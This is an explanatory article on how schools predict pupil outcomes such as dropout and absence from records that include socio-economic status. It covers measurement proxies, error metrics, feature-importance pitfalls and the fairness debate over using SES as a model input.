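# Fairness and bias when schools predict pupils' outcomes from socio-economic status

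## How schools use predictions and how they measure socio-economic status

Schools, education ministries and colleges use statistical models to estimate which pupils are likely to drop out, fail a course, miss too much school or finish a degree. The models use existing school records, such as attendance, marks and suspensions, and often some sign of family poverty. Socio-economic status (SES) is a family's position by income, parental education and occupation, and models include it because it correlates with results. In the 2025 round of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, OECD (2026) found that advantaged pupils scored 85 points higher in science than disadvantaged ones, on average across the OECD's member countries. Schools can use this pattern to find children who need early help, but they can also end up putting children at a disadvantage because of their background. Which of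 these happens depends largely on how the prediction is made and what staff do with it.

### From past records to a flag

Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, split a prediction system into measurement, model learning and action. Suppose a US school district wants to know in September 2026 which of its new ninth graders (about 14 years old) are unlikely to graduate on time in 2030. It has to start from pupils whose results it already knows. The most recent of these finished school in summer 2026 and were in eighth grade in 2021–22. For each pupil, the district's analysts pair predictors with an outcome label. The predictors are whatever the school had on file in eighth grade (absences, marks, suspensions, perhaps lunch status). The outcome label is the recorded result that the model is to predict, in this case whether the pupil graduated within four years.

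The choice of which outcome to predict matters. If the label is on-time graduation, a pupil who graduates after five years counts the same as one who never graduates. Kizilcec and Lee note that college grades can be lower for historically disadvantaged students because of biased marking or poorer access to learning resources. A model that predicts such grades well will reproduce the effects of that bias or unequal access.

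The next step is training, in which software fits the rule that gets closest to the labels from the predictors. The rule may be a regression, which adds up the predictors with a weight on each, or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Either way, the rule captures only correlations, so it doesn't distinguish causes of dropping out from things that merely accompany it. The analysts then apply the rule to the current ninth graders' records to give each pupil a risk score, such as 0.34. The district picks a threshold and flags every pupil whose score passes it.

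As a result, the model always learns from pupils who attended school under earlier conditions. Chronic absence in the US, defined as missing at least 10% of school days, peaked at about 28% of pupils in 2021–22. An absence then may have meant something different from an absence now. *A New Tool Can Predict Absenteeism* (Stephens, 2026) offers some reassurance. It describes a free tool released in July 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank. A district enters each pupil's past attendance, grade level and eligibility for subsidised lunch, and the tool estimates the pupil's percentage chance of being chronically absent in the coming year. In the institute's tests in Indiana and Rhode Island, its accuracy was similar before and after the pandemic. But the tool uses past attendance to predict absence one year ahead, so these tests are weak evidence that predictions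 of graduation four years ahead would stay as accurate.

Someone also has to choose the threshold. Wu, Weiland and Staines (2026) looked for the absence rate that best identifies pupils at risk of poor test results. They used Youden's J, a standard measure that subtracts the share of other pupils above the threshold from the share of at-risk pupils above it. The best thresholds were around 7–8% of days missed in pre-kindergarten and kindergarten and 3–6% in elementary and middle school, well below the customary 10%. But Youden's J gives the two shares equal weight and doesn't account for staffing. A school with two counsellors may have to set a higher threshold because it can't follow up with every pupil a lower one would flag.

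Schools differ most in what they do after a system flags a pupil. The most complete data come from a federal survey of 2,142 public high schools in 2014–15, published in the U.S. Department of Education's *Early Warning Systems* (2016). Among schools with an early warning system, 85% responded to its data with a meeting of teachers and administrators and 83% with a meeting with parents. Only 37% assigned an adult mentor and 30% a case manager. About half said they coordinated the system with their other support programmes only sometimes or rarely. Whether a flag helps a pupil may also depend on SES. *Most Schools Have Early-Warning Systems. Some Kids Are Still Getting Lost* (Sparks, 2024) describes a study by Yusuf Canbolat of one large urban district, where flags improved attendance among chronically absent pupils from high-income families but not among those from poorer families.

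### Counting the errors

An invented district can illustrate most of the terms needed here. It has 1,000 ninth graders, 100 of whom will not graduate on time. The base rate, which is the share of the group with the outcome regardless of any model's predictions, is therefore 10%. The district flags 150 pupils.

| | Will not graduate on time | Will graduate on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 (false alarms) | 150 |
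| Not flagged | 40 (misses) | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 90 false alarms are flagged pupils who would have done fine, and the 40 misses are pupils with no flag who then have the bad outcome. A lower threshold would turn some misses into correct flags but also add false alarms.

The model is right about 870 pupils in 1,000, or 87%. A model that flagged nobody would be right about 900, so an accuracy figure means little without the base rate. The American Enterprise Institute's tool was right 88–92% of the time in testing. In the worst year for absence, a forecast that no pupil would be chronically absent would have been right for about 72% of pupils nationally, and for more in other years. The tool is more accurate than that forecast, but by less than "about 90%" suggests. Base rates also differ between groups. If 20% of pupils on free lunch and 6% of other pupils fail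 to graduate on time, those percentages are the two groups' base rates. Most disputes about fairness start from that kind of gap.

False alarms are harder to count once schools act on the predictions. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the pupils whom the state's system classed as high-risk graduated on time. Some of them may have graduated because a counsellor stepped in, but the records cannot be used to distinguish those pupils from the ones who never needed help.

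Calibration is agreement between scores and results. If 200 pupils each get a risk score of 30%, about 60 of them should turn out to have the outcome. If 90 do, the scores are too low for that group. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If all 1,000 pupils in the earlier example got a score of 10%, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a school tell pupils apart. A useful model also has to rank pupils by risk. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a random pupil with the outcome higher than a random pupil without it. Suppose two pupils who dropped out had scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and three who graduated had 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The dropout has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model can do well on one measure and badly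 on the other, since halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged.

### From checklists to statewide models

An early warning system scores or flags pupils by their risk of a bad outcome, usually dropping out, so that staff can act early. Perdomo and colleagues trace the American systems to the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which made states collect far more data, and to two 2007 studies in low-income, mostly Black and Hispanic public schools in Chicago and Philadelphia. The "ABC" indicators (attendance, behaviour and coursework) came from these studies.

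The early systems needed no machine learning. Education Week (2011) reported that officials in Minneapolis went through the middle-school records of incoming ninth graders and flagged those who were failing maths or English, had two or more suspensions and attended 80% of the time or less. Anyone could check this rule by hand. By contrast, Wisconsin's statewide model, in use since 2012, draws on more than 40 predictors, including family income.

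By 2014–15, 52% of public high schools in the federal survey had an early warning system. Most systems kept to the "ABCs" (attendance, behaviour and course performance), with 92% holding attendance data and 91% holding course grades. Some also included homelessness and involvement with the criminal justice system, and this was more common in schools with poorer pupils. Among schools with a system, 48% of high-poverty schools included data on homelessness, compared with 36% of low-poverty schools. For involvement with the criminal justice system, the figures were 47% and 38%. Two pupils in the same circumstances could therefore have different records depending on which school they attended.

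In June 2025, 62% of all public schools used a "universal screening tool" to identify pupils at risk, according to Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025), which reprints findings of the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). This figure and the earlier one don't show a trend, because the newer one measures something broader. The question in NCES's *School Pulse Panel June 2025 Survey* (2025) gave "early warning system" as one of several names for such a tool, and the panel includes elementary schools, which the earlier survey left out. Sparks notes that the emphasis has meanwhile shifted towards chronic absence, which rose steeply with the pandemic.

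### Help, sorting and money

Schools use early warning systems to direct help to struggling pupils, so a high risk score should, at least in principle, benefit the pupil who gets it. A false alarm takes up some staff time and may label the pupil unnecessarily, while a miss leaves a struggling pupil without help.

When a college or exam authority instead uses a prediction to sort pupils, by deciding admission, a class track or a grade, a poor forecast disadvantages the pupil. Kizilcec and Lee consider a college whose staff read only applications with a predicted chance of success above a cut-off. An applicant below the cut-off who would have done well never gets the chance to show it. The best-known real case is the formula that replaced cancelled exams in 2020. Baker and Hawn recount in *Algorithmic Bias in Education* that it gave poorer grades to pupils in state-funded schools and better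 ones to pupils in smaller independent schools.

The third use is distributing money to schools. Funding depends on how many low-income or at-risk pupils a school has, and teachers may never see an individual pupil's score or status. Most American formulas use a simple count of pupils from low-income families, while Nevada has replaced family income with a predicted risk score. An error in one child's record has little effect on a school's funding, but errors in the same direction across a whole school change it substantially.

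A tool designed for one purpose can later be used for another. Baker and Hawn give the example of a model designed to spot disengaged students so that teachers could respond, which somebody then uses to assign participation grades. The model still produces the same scores, but a high score now leads to a penalty instead of support.

### Measuring socio-economic status

School records don't contain socio-economic status itself, so each system uses a proxy that captures part of it. American systems mostly use free or reduced-price lunch status. Children qualify for free meals if their family's income is at or below 130% of the federal poverty line, and for reduced-price meals up to 185%. For a family of four, the Center for American Progress puts these limits at $42,900 and $61,050 a year. The measure therefore sorts families into only three groups, and a family just above the upper limit falls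 into the same group as one with a far higher income.

Free-lunch enrolment can also include pupils whose family income is too high to qualify. In Education Next's *A Poor Poverty Measure* (2023), Ishtiaque Fazlul, Cory Koedel and Eric Parsons checked Missouri's lunch records for 2016–17 against two other sources. Free-lunch enrolment was 39% higher than one source implied and 47% higher than the other. Parents report their income on forms that mostly go unverified. Families save on food and districts can gain funding, so the incentives all favour over-enrolment.

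Whole-school free meals add to the problem. Under the Community Eligibility Provision, a school with enough poor pupils may feed everybody free and stop collecting application forms. If a school of 500 with 250 pupils from poor families joins, Missouri and many other states record all 500 as on free lunch. Lunch status then can't distinguish poor pupils from others within that school, and the better-off half will look poor in a statewide model. Fazlul and his co-authors attributed about a quarter to a third of Missouri's excess to this provision. Its share is probably larger today, since a record 55,362 schools with 27.6 million children are participating in 2025–26, according to *Community Eligibility*, from the anti-hunger group Food Research & Action Center.

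Lunch status still has some value. *Capturing more than poverty*, a 2017 Census Bureau working paper, linked pupils' records to their families' tax returns in one California district. The published version added Oregon. According to its abstract in Education Research Report (2018), lunch categories capture relatively little of the variation in household income, but they pick up some educational disadvantage that income on a tax return does not. That extra information may be an advantage in predicting school results, but the weak link to income is a serious problem for any claim that a model "uses income".

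The main alternative is direct certification. States match school rolls with the records of benefit programmes, chiefly food assistance (SNAP), and certify the matching children for free meals without a form. The Data Quality Campaign's *Toward a Better Measure* (2022) recommends it partly because it spares schools the paperwork. An Oregon study reviewed by the Fordham Institute found that certification through SNAP followed families' economic circumstances most closely, while the state's usual measure, which counts every pupil in schools that give free meals to all, was too high and barely changed from year to year.

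Direct certification misses poor families who never sign up for benefits. Who it counts also varies by state, since some states admit families to SNAP at up to 200% of the poverty line and Missouri does not. Changes in the law affect the count too. *How Changes to HR 1 Affect Direct Certification and School Districts* predicts that counts will fall after cuts to benefit eligibility that took effect in November 2025. A child may then be as poor as before but look better off in the data the model uses.

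Neighbourhood data don't require families to fill in forms. NCES estimates poverty around each school from the census incomes of nearby households. These estimates can misrepresent a school's pupils, because neighbours' incomes differ and the school may draw pupils from elsewhere. This may not matter much for averages. *School-Level Poverty in Education Survey Research* (Seaman, Eagan and Setodji, 2026) replaced school lunch data with other school-level measures when weighting a survey, and the population estimates hardly changed. That result does not show that a postcode reliably indicates an individual child's family circumstances.

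Parental education is more stable than income and closer to what researchers mean by SES, but it doesn't reflect a parent's recent job loss. It is one of three parts of PISA's index of economic, social and cultural status (ESCS), together with parents' occupation and home possessions. Possible items in the American questionnaire for 2025 included a garage, a swimming pool and domestic workers. The index has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across OECD countries. Its data come from pupils' own answers and were unavailable for 11% of pupils on average across the OECD, according to the UK government's *PISA 2025 national report for England*. The index is the most detailed of these measures, but also the one a school is least likely to have for an individual pupil.

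### How strong the link is

The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that, on that index, SES accounted for 12% of the variation in science scores within countries in 2025, on average across the OECD. This equals a correlation of about 0.35 (the square root of 0.12), on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of this size is large enough to produce very different prospects for groups. In the most disadvantaged quarter, 37% of pupils were low performers, compared with 12% in the most advantaged quarter.

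Socio-economic status is a weak guide to how an individual pupil will perform. Suppose a school system flagged the poorest quarter of pupils as likely low performers and used no other information. Based on the OECD's averages, 63% of the flagged pupils would not be low performers. Since about a quarter of all pupils are low performers, the system would also miss about 63% of them. These errors are a good reason for the models to include attendance and earlier marks, as they do.

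The strength of the link also varies by country and by how SES is measured. SES explained 6% of the variation in science scores in Canada, 9% in England and 12% in Singapore. In England, the most and least disadvantaged quarters on the PISA index were 81 points apart in science, while pupils eligible for free school meals at some point in the past six years were 48 points behind everyone else. The second gap is smaller partly because "everyone else" includes many pupils whose families are only slightly better off. A model that has only the free school meals record is limited to this cruder split.

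## What it means for socio-economic status to be a leading predictor

A leading predictor is one that ranks near the top on a stated measure of importance. Researchers often rank the predictors in models that combine SES with attendance, marks and other records, and SES regularly comes near the top. However, the usual measures can rank SES differently for the same pupils.

### Three ways to measure importance

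The simplest measure is permutation importance. Analysts score a trained model, for example by its AUC. They then shuffle one column of the data, such as lunch status, so that each pupil gets another pupil's entry, and score the model again without retraining it. *Permutation feature importance*, a guide to the widely used software library scikit-learn, defines a predictor's importance as the original score minus the average score over several shuffles. If the AUC is 0.83 and falls to an average of 0.81 when lunch status is shuffled, the importance of lunch status is 0.02.

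That number applies only to the model tested. If a model makes poor use of lunch status, shuffling its values barely reduces the model's performance, even though a better model might depend on it. The ranking of predictors can also change with the score analysts use to measure performance. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the choice of score can be critical when the outcome is rare, as dropping out usually is.

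Tree models have their own measure of a predictor's importance, often called gain. Each split in a decision tree divides pupils into two groups, and a useful split makes the groups less mixed. Mixing is commonly measured by Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the base rate. A group in which 10% fail to graduate has an impurity of 0.18. If lunch status splits it into groups with base rates of 20% and 6%, the average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to about 0.172, a gain of about 0.008. The importance of lunch status is the sum of the gains from every split that uses it. This measure is strongly biased towards predictors with many distinct values, because they offer more places to split, so a finely graded SES index will tend to outrank a yes-or-no lunch record even if the two predict results equally well.

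SHAP values divide the prediction for a single pupil among the factors behind it. They are based on a 1953 idea from game theory for sharing winnings among the members of a team. Suppose the average risk score is 10% overall, 20% for pupils on free lunch, 40% for pupils with low marks and 44% for pupils with both. If an analyst takes lunch status into account first, it adds 10 points and low marks then add 24. In the opposite order, low marks add 30 points and lunch status adds 4. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so for a pupil with both, lunch status gets 7 points and marks get 27. Added to the average of 10%, these give the pupil's score of 44%.

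Researchers usually rank predictors for a whole population by averaging the size of these contributions over all pupils, ignoring the plus and minus signs. A high rank therefore doesn't show whether a low income raises or lowers the prediction.

### Correlated predictors share the credit

SES is correlated with almost everything else in a school's records, and this affects its rank among predictors. If analysts shuffle family income among pupils but leave parental education alone, parental education still gives the model much of the same information, so the model's accuracy falls only a little and income looks unimportant.

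Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, worked out the size of this effect for a simple case with linear relations and normally distributed data. Suppose two predictors each have a correlation of τ with the outcome and a correlation of c with each other. If all the variables have a variance of 1 and importance is the rise in average squared error after shuffling, each predictor has an importance of

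2 × (τ / (1 + c))²

Suppose income and parental education each have a correlation of 0.35 with test scores. Either one alone would have an importance of 0.245. If they have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and both are in the model, each drops to 0.109. An unrelated predictor with a correlation of only 0.25 has an importance of 0.125 and so outranks both. If analysts instead shuffled income and education together, keeping each family's pair of values intact, the pair would have an importance of 0.327. A model with several measures of family background may therefore depend heavily on background even if no single measure ranks near the top.

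Adding earlier marks to the model reduces the importance of SES even more, because they usually predict results much better than SES does. Suppose SES has a correlation of 0.35 with both earlier and current marks, and earlier marks have a correlation of 0.7 with current ones. By the general version of the formula, adding earlier marks cuts the importance of SES from 0.245 to 0.029, a fall of almost nine-tenths, although poor pupils are just as far behind as before. The importance of earlier marks falls only from 0.98, in a model without SES, to 0.87.

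Shuffling one column to measure its importance creates pupils who hardly exist, such as the child of two surgeons with a family income below the poverty line, and the model has had no similar pupils to learn from. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) attributes distorted rankings in random forests to such cases, whereas linear models in its simulations kept the correct order. In the simulations of *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation* (2024), all methods gave similar rankings when the predictors were uncorrelated. At correlations of 0.5 or more, shuffling ranked some predictors too high in random forests, while a method designed to allow for correlation ranked some too low. If SES ranks fifth, readers therefore can't assume that its real importance is greater.

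### Before and after there are grades

The formula suggests that SES should lead mainly when a model has no earlier results. Published rankings mostly fit this. *AI-Driven Early Warning Systems for Student Success* (2025) describes a model that identifies students at risk as early as the second week of a course, without assessment results. The student's region accounted for 28% of total importance and the deprivation band of the home area for 11%, far more than anything students had done on the course. Clicks on course materials accounted for only 1%. If these are the usual gain figures for a decision tree, part of region's lead may come from its having many categories.

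International tests produce similar rankings. PISA tests each pupil only once, so its data include no earlier score to use as a predictor. *Explainable AI for Predicting and Understanding Mathematics Achievement* (2025) reports that SES dominated the rankings for mathematics across ten countries in the 2018 round, although motivation and engagement sometimes rivalled it. In *A Multi-level Analysis of Factors Associated with Student Performance* (2025), which uses Brazil's national assessment, the strongest predictor was the average SES of the pupil's school, and the mother's education and the number of bedrooms at home also ranked highly. The school average's first place is hard to interpret, because averaging smooths out mistakes in individual pupils' answers and the average also reflects whatever else schools with richer pupils have in common.

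SES ranked much lower in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025), where the model had detailed records of students' grades, re-enrolments and interruptions. Removing the socio-economic predictors still made the model less accurate. The paper's explanation is that background affects outcomes indirectly, through the academic record. That is plausible, since poverty can lower early marks and low marks can lead to dropping out. But the ranking shows only that the predictors overlap, and it would look the same if a third factor, such as a weak local school, affected both the poverty measure and the marks.

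### When the outcome label contains SES

A predictor can also lead because of how researchers define the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence, Academic Resilience, and Gender Equity in Education Systems* (Trejo-Macotela, González-Peralta and colleagues, 2026) used PISA 2022 data on 613,744 pupils in 80 education systems to predict "academic resilience", or doing well despite a disadvantaged background. It counted pupils as resilient if they were in the bottom quarter of their country on PISA's SES index and the top quarter in mathematics. Only 16,363 pupils, or 2.7%, met both conditions.

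The models had six inputs, including reading and science scores from the same round of PISA. The highest AUC was 0.941, from CatBoost, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence. Its importance figures add up to about 100:

| Predictor | Importance |
|---|---|
| Migration status | 38.06 |
| SES index | 31.05 |
| Grade repetition | 13.99 |
| Science score | 11.03 |
| Reading score | 5.13 |
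| Gender | 0.73 |

These are probably CatBoost's default figures, which measure how much the prediction changes on average when a predictor's value changes, according to CatBoost's *Feature importance*.

The SES index was bound to rank high because every resilient pupil is, by definition, in the poorest quarter, so the index alone rules out most other pupils. A rough calculation shows that knowing only whether a pupil is in the poorest quarter gives an AUC of about 0.89, with no information about how anyone does at school. If every pupil in that quarter scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, about 77.1% of the pupils who are not resilient score below every resilient pupil. The other 22.9% tie with the resilient pupils, and the AUC counts a tie as half, so the result is 0.771 plus half of 0.229, or about 0.89.

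This figure is approximate because the quarters are defined within each country and the listed inputs don't include the country, so the model can't apply an exact cut-off. The same index value can place a pupil in the poorest quarter of a rich country and well above it in a poor one. This may also help explain why migration status ranked first. Rich countries tend to have both more migrants and higher cut-offs, so migration status may help the model estimate the cut-off. Trejo-Macotela and colleagues instead point to the high ambitions of some migrant families, and both explanations could be partly right.

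The CatBoost model should be judged on how well it distinguishes resilient pupils from other poor pupils. Its overall AUC of 0.941 is a poor measure of this, since it is compatible with an AUC of anything from about 0.74 to 1 within the poorest quarter. The error figures are more informative. When the model labelled a pupil resilient, it was right 16.5% of the time, and it found 82% of the resilient pupils. Labelling the entire poorest quarter resilient would be right about 11% of the time and find all of them. The model is better than this crude rule at avoiding wrong labels, but its AUC makes the improvement look larger than it is.

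Trejo-Macotela and colleagues acknowledge that the SES index has a "dual role" as part of the label and as a predictor. They say that this may make the label and the predictor dependent on each other, and that readers should treat the results as conditional associations. They also write that the prominence of the index confirms earlier research on educational inequality, but their model can't support that. The earlier research found that poorer pupils tend to get lower scores, whereas in this model a pupil has to be poor to get the favourable label.

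They checked the model's fairness by gender only. It labelled 15.5% of boys and 11.0% of girls resilient, a ratio of 1.40. It correctly identified 85.0% of the resilient boys and 79.7% of the resilient girls, a gap of 5.3 percentage points. They left checks by SES and migration status to future research. A check by SES would be awkward because only pupils in the poorest quarter can count as resilient, so there would be no correct positive predictions for other pupils to compare. They could have checked by migration status, their top predictor, with the data they had.

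### Comparing poor pupils with one another

A better design keeps the same definition of resilience but includes only disadvantaged pupils, so that SES no longer determines who can get the label. Borgonovi, Ferrara and colleagues (2026) did this in *Longitudinal insights into academic resilience in PISA in Italy*, using 1,333 tenth graders from the poorest quarter of their sample. They also linked the pupils' PISA 2018 results to national mathematics tests from grades 5 and 8, which let them add earlier achievement and school information step by step and see how the association between the remaining SES differences and resilience changed. The table gives the rise in a pupil's chance of reaching the top quarter in mathematics for each standard deviation of SES.

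| Information in the model | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SES, gender and migration background | 9.7 |
| Grade 8 mathematics added | 5.9 |
| School conditions and type of school added | 3.4 |
| School's average SES added | 1.1 |
| Grade 5 mathematics added | 0.7 |

Only the figure of 9.7 is statistically distinguishable from zero. Grade 8 mathematics was the strongest predictor. In the first model that included it, pupils in the top quarter on that test were 32 percentage points more likely to be resilient than those in the bottom quarter. The drop from 3.4 to 1.1 is harder to interpret because it comes from adding another measure of SES, the school's average. That measure had a separate association of about 7 points, so it accounted for part of the association previously attributed to family SES.

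SES mattered more in Borgonovi and colleagues' full sample of 5,323 pupils. In a model that controlled for school conditions and school type, pupils in the richest quarter were 11.6 percentage points more likely than those in the poorest quarter to reach the top in mathematics. Adding grade 8 scores reduced this gap to 8.9 points, so earlier achievement accounted for about a quarter of it.

An extra standard deviation in grade 8 scores raised the chance of reaching the top quarter by about 10 percentage points for the poorest pupils and about 22 for the richest. Between grades 8 and 10, when Italian pupils move into academic, technical or vocational schools, the share of the poorest group in the top quarter fell from 22% to 14%, while the richest group's share barely changed, from 37% to 36%. A model that gives earlier marks the same weight for everyone would tend to overestimate the later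 results of poor pupils with high marks. This is relevant to whether SES should be an input, even where it ranks low as a predictor.

*Determinants of Latin American Students Academic Resilience* (Delprato, 2025) used PISA 2022 data and 65 predictors to study resilience among the poorest 40% of pupils in nine countries. The results depend heavily on how resilience is defined. Under the main definition, pupils were resilient if they reached basic proficiency in mathematics, reading and science, and 21% did. The number of digital devices at home was among the leading predictors by SHAP value, along with gender, homework, grade repetition, paid work and books at home. Resilient pupils had 7.8 devices on average, and the others had 6.4. Home possessions are part of PISA's SES index, so SES still ranked high within the poorest 40%, in the form of devices and books.

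When Delprato defined resilience another way, school characteristics became the top predictors, led by the share of disadvantaged pupils. Delprato describes this version as resilience after allowing for SES. But the formula as written labels pupils by an estimated probability that depends only on family SES, the school's average SES and adjustments for the school and country. Two equally poor pupils at the same school would get the same label even if one did far better on the test. The high rank of school disadvantage is then partly a result of how the label is defined, much as the rank of SES was in the 80-system study.

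### Predictors, causes and levers

A predictor helps to forecast an outcome. A cause is something that, if changed, would change the outcome, and a lever is a cause that the people using the model can change. Schools that want to help pupils need to know which predictors are levers, and importance measures don't show this.

Lunch status is a predictor that can change without any change in a pupil's prospects. When a school starts giving free meals to everyone, a statewide model may immediately raise the risk scores of the school's better-off pupils, because their records now show free lunch. Their families are no poorer and their chances of graduating are no worse. If anything, the free meals might help them slightly.

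Causes are harder to establish. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (Paz, 2026) covers 16,868 engineering students at an Argentine university who stayed for at least two terms. Among those who had passed at most one subject by the end of their second term, 50.4% dropped out within three years of enrolling, compared with 15.0% of the others. After adjusting for how many subjects students had signed up for, Paz estimated that slow early progress raised the chance of dropping out by 25.3 percentage points. Having to repeat Algebra, a well-known warning sign, had an estimated direct effect of 12.7 points. On these estimates, a programme that only prevented students from repeating Algebra would leave the larger problem of slow early progress unaddressed.

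But the university had no data on students' SES. A student who works long hours to support a family may both pass fewer subjects and be more likely to leave, so some of the 25.3 points may reflect poverty. Paz calculates that a hidden factor would need to be associated with a roughly sevenfold difference in both slow progress and dropout to explain the whole effect. A much weaker factor could still explain part of it, so the estimate is stronger evidence that early progress matters than of how much it matters.

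Even when a predictor is a real cause of the outcome, the person looking at the score may not be able to change it. How well an Italian pupil does in grade 8 mathematics probably affects how well they cope in grade 10, since later mathematics builds on earlier work. A grade 7 teacher could have changed the grade 8 result, but an upper-secondary teacher can't.

Some things an institution could change don't appear in importance rankings. The Argentine students all faced the same rules about which subjects they had to pass before taking others. If every student has the same value in a column, shuffling it changes nothing, so its importance is exactly zero. Paz nevertheless argues that the university should reconsider the pace and order of these subjects, because students who fall behind early can't take the next ones. That may be the most effective change available, but the study can't measure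 its effect because all the students had the same rules.

A government can raise family income through benefits or tax credits. A school counsellor can't, but may be able to help with some of the effects of low income, such as the cost of travel or the lack of a quiet place to study. The counsellor can't tell from SES's high rank as a predictor which of these problems a particular pupil has.

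## Whether socio-economic status should be an input to the model

Schools that already have pupils' marks and attendance can choose whether to add SES to the model. Opponents of including it would use it only to check the results. Supporters think that leaving it out leads to misinterpreting the other records. Both sides usually argue about demographic attributes in general, with race as the main example, and some of their points apply to SES better than others.

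### What remains after dropping income

Leaving income out of a model doesn't remove its influence, because some other predictors, called proxies, carry part of the same information. Suppose a district has 1,400 pupils, 400 of them from low-income families. As in the earlier example, 20% of the low-income pupils and 6% of the others will not graduate on time. The district drops income from its model and counts how many of three signs appear in each pupil's record: a postcode in a poor area, frequent absence and a recent change of school. Each pupil's risk score is the share of all pupils with the same number of signs who don't graduate on time.

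| Signs | Low-income pupils (not graduating) | Other pupils (not graduating) | Risk score without income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 (6) | 710 (26) | 4% |
| 1 | 100 (13) | 200 (17) | 10% |
| 2 | 120 (26) | 80 (14) | 20% |
| 3 | 90 (35) | 10 (3) | 38% |

The average score is about 18% for low-income pupils and 6.8% for the others, a gap of 11 points. If the model also used income, the averages would match the two base rates and the gap would be 14 points. The three signs therefore reproduce about four-fifths of that gap, even without income as an input.

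Deleting the three signs as well may not be an improvement. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes proxies from mediating variables. A pure proxy predicts the outcome only because it is correlated with the demographic attribute. The paper's example is the cheese that the US government used to hand out to poor families. If all poor families and no others get the cheese, it predicts dropout exactly as well as poverty does, so removing poverty from the model but keeping the cheese changes nothing. A mediating variable also affects the outcome itself. For example, poverty may cause absences, but absences make any pupil, rich or poor, more likely to drop out.

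In the invented district, postcode is mostly a proxy for SES and absence is mostly a mediating variable. A change of school could be either, since it may disrupt a child's learning and may also indicate insecure housing. A district that wants to keep SES out of its scores has a good reason to drop postcode too, but if it dropped absence, it would lose one of the few predictors that staff can do something about.

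### The case for leaving it out

Baker and colleagues argue that schools should use demographic data, including eligibility for free meals, to check models and only rarely as an input. Their argument starts from the fact that schools can't change these attributes. A school can help a homeless pupil attend more often, but it usually can't provide housing. They call it "a form of demographic destiny" when poverty raises a pupil's risk score and keeps raising it however well the school supports that pupil.

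A school can't change a pupil's SES, but that alone is not enough to rule it out as an input. The pupil's risk score can still fall if their attendance and marks improve. If support closes the gap between poor pupils and others, retraining will also reduce the weight the model gives to poverty, though slowly, because the model learns from earlier cohorts. Schools can't change last year's marks either, and nobody proposes leaving those out.

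A better argument, made earlier, is that a counsellor can't tell from SES what kind of help a pupil needs. One reply is that the score only has to identify who needs attention, and the counsellor can then look at the pupil's record. Baker and colleagues answer that including SES can push more useful predictors out of the model. They point to deployed models in which a single demographic variable accounted for more than a quarter of the predictive power.

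Whether this matters depends on what staff use the model for. In the example district, pupils with two signs score 16 points higher than pupils with none if the model leaves income out. Among low-income pupils alone the difference is 15 points, and among the others it is about 14. Without income, the estimated effect of the signs includes some of the effect of income, so the model would exaggerate what the district could gain by, for example, reducing absence. The same applies to homelessness, which in a diagram used by Baker and colleagues reduces a pupil's chance of graduating both directly and by lowering attendance. In a simple regression, including homelessness should make the role of attendance easier to assess, because it separates the two effects. Baker and colleagues say it makes this harder, which is more convincing for models that select only some of the correlated predictors,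 and for dashboards that show staff only the top few reasons for a score, where "low income" could replace "absent 20 days", a more useful fact for the counsellor.

Including demographic attributes can also make a biased outcome label, such as unfair course grades, more harmful. Baker and colleagues describe an early conference paper by Wolff and others in which adding an unnamed demographic variable improved predictions of course grades. In the discussion afterwards, the researchers revealed that the variable was race. When two students had identical assignment grades and participation, the one from a historically disadvantaged racial group tended to get the lower course grade. If the instructors were marking unfairly, warning them that the student was at risk would do little to solve the problem. The gap might also come from parts of the course that assignment grades and participation didn't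 measure, so the case doesn't prove that the marking was biased.

The same could happen with SES wherever staff decide the outcome, as they do with course grades and suspensions. The danger is smaller if the model predicts dropping out, though poor pupils may drop out because of how the school has treated them. Baker and colleagues add that a teacher who learns that a pupil's background puts them at risk may expect less of them and so help bring about the bad result. They suggest measuring staff's beliefs before and after several months of using a system, which would test this directly.

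Demographic categories are also crude. In Seattle, nearly 40% of the pupils recorded as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home, so one category covers children with very different histories. Lunch status is especially crude because it can count many better-off pupils as poor.

### Two pupils with the same record

A model that includes SES gives different scores to pupils who have the same school record but differ in SES. In the example district, 13% of low-income pupils with one sign fail to graduate on time, compared with 8.5% of other such pupils. A model that includes income would score these two groups differently, while the model without it gives both 10%.

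Under a common definition of fairness, called individual fairness, a system should treat similar individuals similarly. This principle can't settle whether SES belongs in the model because, as Kizilcec and Lee point out, somebody must first decide which characteristics make people similar. Many people find it unfair for a model to give different predictions to two pupils who differ only in family income, and the principle supports them if income doesn't count. If income does count, the pupils aren't similar, and treating them the same ignores a real difference in risk.

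Whether the prediction is used to help pupils or to sort them matters more. A college that refuses an applicant because others from poor families did badly penalises that applicant for other people's results, whereas an offer of tutoring doesn't. Baker and colleagues similarly expect less harm where the stakes are low or where students make the final choice themselves, as when software suggests colleges for a student to apply to.

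Help can also be scarce, so giving it to one pupil means withholding it from another. Suppose the district can support 220 pupils. Whether or not the model includes income, it ranks the 100 pupils with three signs first. Without income, it ranks the 200 pupils with two signs equally, so the district fills the remaining 120 places from among them at random. With income, all 120 places go to the low-income pupils with two signs.

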